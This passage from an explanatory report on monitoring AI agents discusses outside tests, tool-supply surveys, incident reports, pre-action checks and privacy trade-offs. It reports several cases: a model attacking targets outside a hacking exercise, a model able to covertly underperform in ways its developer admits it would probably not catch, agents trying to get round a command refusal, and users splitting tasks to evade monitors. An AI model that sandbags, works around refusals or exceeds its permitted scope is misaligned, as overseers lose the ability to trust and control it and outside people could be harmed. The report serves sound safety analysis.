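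In a less reassuring outside test, UK AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would attack real systems.

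Transformer, a publication about AI, judged that Astra would be very hard to monitor or control. It quoted OpenAI's admission that the company would probably not catch the model if it covertly underperformed. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. That is one researcher's suspicion, and in OpenAI's tests the model showed it could covertly underperform mainly when asked to. But a model that can hide an ability during a test would undermine both measurements before release and monitoring afterwards.

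OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model behaves well, though it has not specified the limit. It is studying monitors that use a model's internal activity, which might still work when the model writes nothing down.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in internal monitoring too. METR (2026) found several vulnerabilities during a three-week exercise at Anthropic, and in October 2026 it reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

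### Monitoring the supply of tools

A developer that examines only its own traffic may notice a new tool only after agents have begun to use it. Somebody could instead monitor the places where people publish tools. Stein did this for public Model Context Protocol servers in the UK AISI paper *How are AI agents used?*, analysing 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein's reason was that developers, researchers and governments know little about what agents do and how consequential their tasks are.

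The study sorted tools into three groups. Perception tools obtain data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* reports that most use was for programming, and that use was shifting towards action tools. AISI also found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets.

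Developers could use this kind of survey as a trigger for reassessment, which release-based rules lack. If someone publishes a server that controls laboratory equipment, a developer that monitors public tools could test its model with that server right away, before any customer has ordered a dangerous experiment. The survey doesn't require access to private conversations. But a published tool may have no users, and a hacking group has no reason to publish its best scaffold. Tool descriptions may also be wrong, as in ChainCaps, where careless descriptions ruined the protection.

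A registry would make the survey easier. Suppliers would list each tool with its owner and functions, and agents could refuse any tool that was unlisted or withdrawn. Attackers who run their own scaffolds would ignore the registry, so it would mainly protect honest users from bad tools.

A laboratory or bank that receives an order often can't tell whether an agent sent it, which model the agent uses or who is responsible for it. An agent identifier attached to each request would provide this information, and would let the bank report a suspicious agent to the developer that can stop it. OpenAI's code for end users serves part of this purpose, but only between OpenAI and its own customers. To be useful to the bank, an identifier would have to work across companies and be protected against forgery. Even then, a missing identifier would reveal little about whether an agent sent the order, because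 people can also place orders without one.

Incident reports let organisations learn from each other's accidents. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes UK AISI's report of its own mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a hacking test acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute found 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. The attacks failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

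*UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, by Abdullahi, reports that UK AISI responded to the actions with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring. UK AISI could not tell whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. The report is more useful than most because it includes the number of attempts, which lets other testers estimate how often to expect such behaviour under similar conditions.

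### What monitoring can't see or can't stop in time

O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that the developer still controls, because nobody can enforce most of these corrections on open-weight models. A cloud provider could monitor an open-weight model running on its computers, but not one running on an attacker's own machine.

Open weights can also weaken the monitoring of closed models. In a second hypothetical case, O'Brien and colleagues describe users who run a leaked model to invent attacks on a closed model's filters. The closed model's developer can't fix the filters as fast as users find new weaknesses with the leaked model, and it withdraws its model completely after dangerous biological information gets out. The developer considers keeping access open for trusted customers, but fears that attackers would use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

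Users can also avoid notice by splitting a task into permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, which OpenAI lists among the threats to Astra. The company has widened what its monitoring covers for high-risk users. This helps if all the steps go through OpenAI, but not if an attacker divides them between several companies' models. Developers could share information about suspicious patterns, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, within the limits of competition and privacy law. The target, such as a bank or laboratory, may be better placed than any AI company to notice an attack, because the steps come together there.

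Delayed monitoring suits long tasks with many steps, but a single irreversible action needs a check beforehand. A monitor that takes ten minutes to raise an alarm can't stop an agent from emailing a salary spreadsheet in a second, though it may be quick enough against a long attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network took 15.4 hours, so an alarm after ten minutes would have come about 1% of the way through.

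When a Codex agent tries to run a command outside its isolated environment, a second model reviews the command and can refuse it. Agents may try to get round a refusal. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command, and Astra never did. Kasneci and Kasneci would apply this principle more widely, so that the model only proposes actions and a separate system authorises them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's approval, and high-risk ones would need independent verification.

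Checking every action before an agent takes it would slow agents down, and approval by a person doesn't protect anyone if that person approves actions without checking them. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to say no, human oversight can exist in name only. For example, an office manager who has to approve 60 emails before lunch is unlikely to read all of them carefully.

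### The privacy objection

Monitoring an agent exposes much more private information than monitoring a chat. The record may contain a user's email, medical reports and company files, including information about people who have never used the product. In the base-rate example, about 1,000 of the 1,009 flagged sessions belong to people who did nothing wrong, and a reviewer might open any of them. Storing these records would also attract thieves, and a government could demand access to them.

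Supporters of monitoring can reply that software does nearly all the reading. With the second check from the example, people would review 18 of every million sessions, about 10 of them harmless. Critics may answer that this still means searching everyone to find a few offenders, and that a company can later extend the search to merely embarrassing or politically unwelcome material. Strict limits on what the monitor looks for would partly answer that objection, but outsiders can't easily verify them.

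Another option is to keep less data. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, under which it does not store the content of their requests but still runs misalignment monitoring. The drawback is that alerts come without a reason, users get no detailed explanation, and a chat that has ended can't resume. OpenAI also has less information for checking whether an alert was a false alarm. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps data from customers of Mythos, its most capable model, for 30 days by default.

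O'Brien and colleagues suggest that encryption could let a monitor check requests without exposing them to the company's staff. However, a person would still have to see some evidence before deciding whether to ban an account.

If monitoring becomes too intrusive, some users will move to open-weight models on their own computers, where no AI company can see what they do. Lawyers and doctors might switch to keep their files confidential, and criminals might switch to avoid detection. To keep the lawyers and doctors without helping criminals hide, a developer could offer zero data retention only to customers whose identity it has checked. Those customers would have to give up their anonymity to keep their files private.
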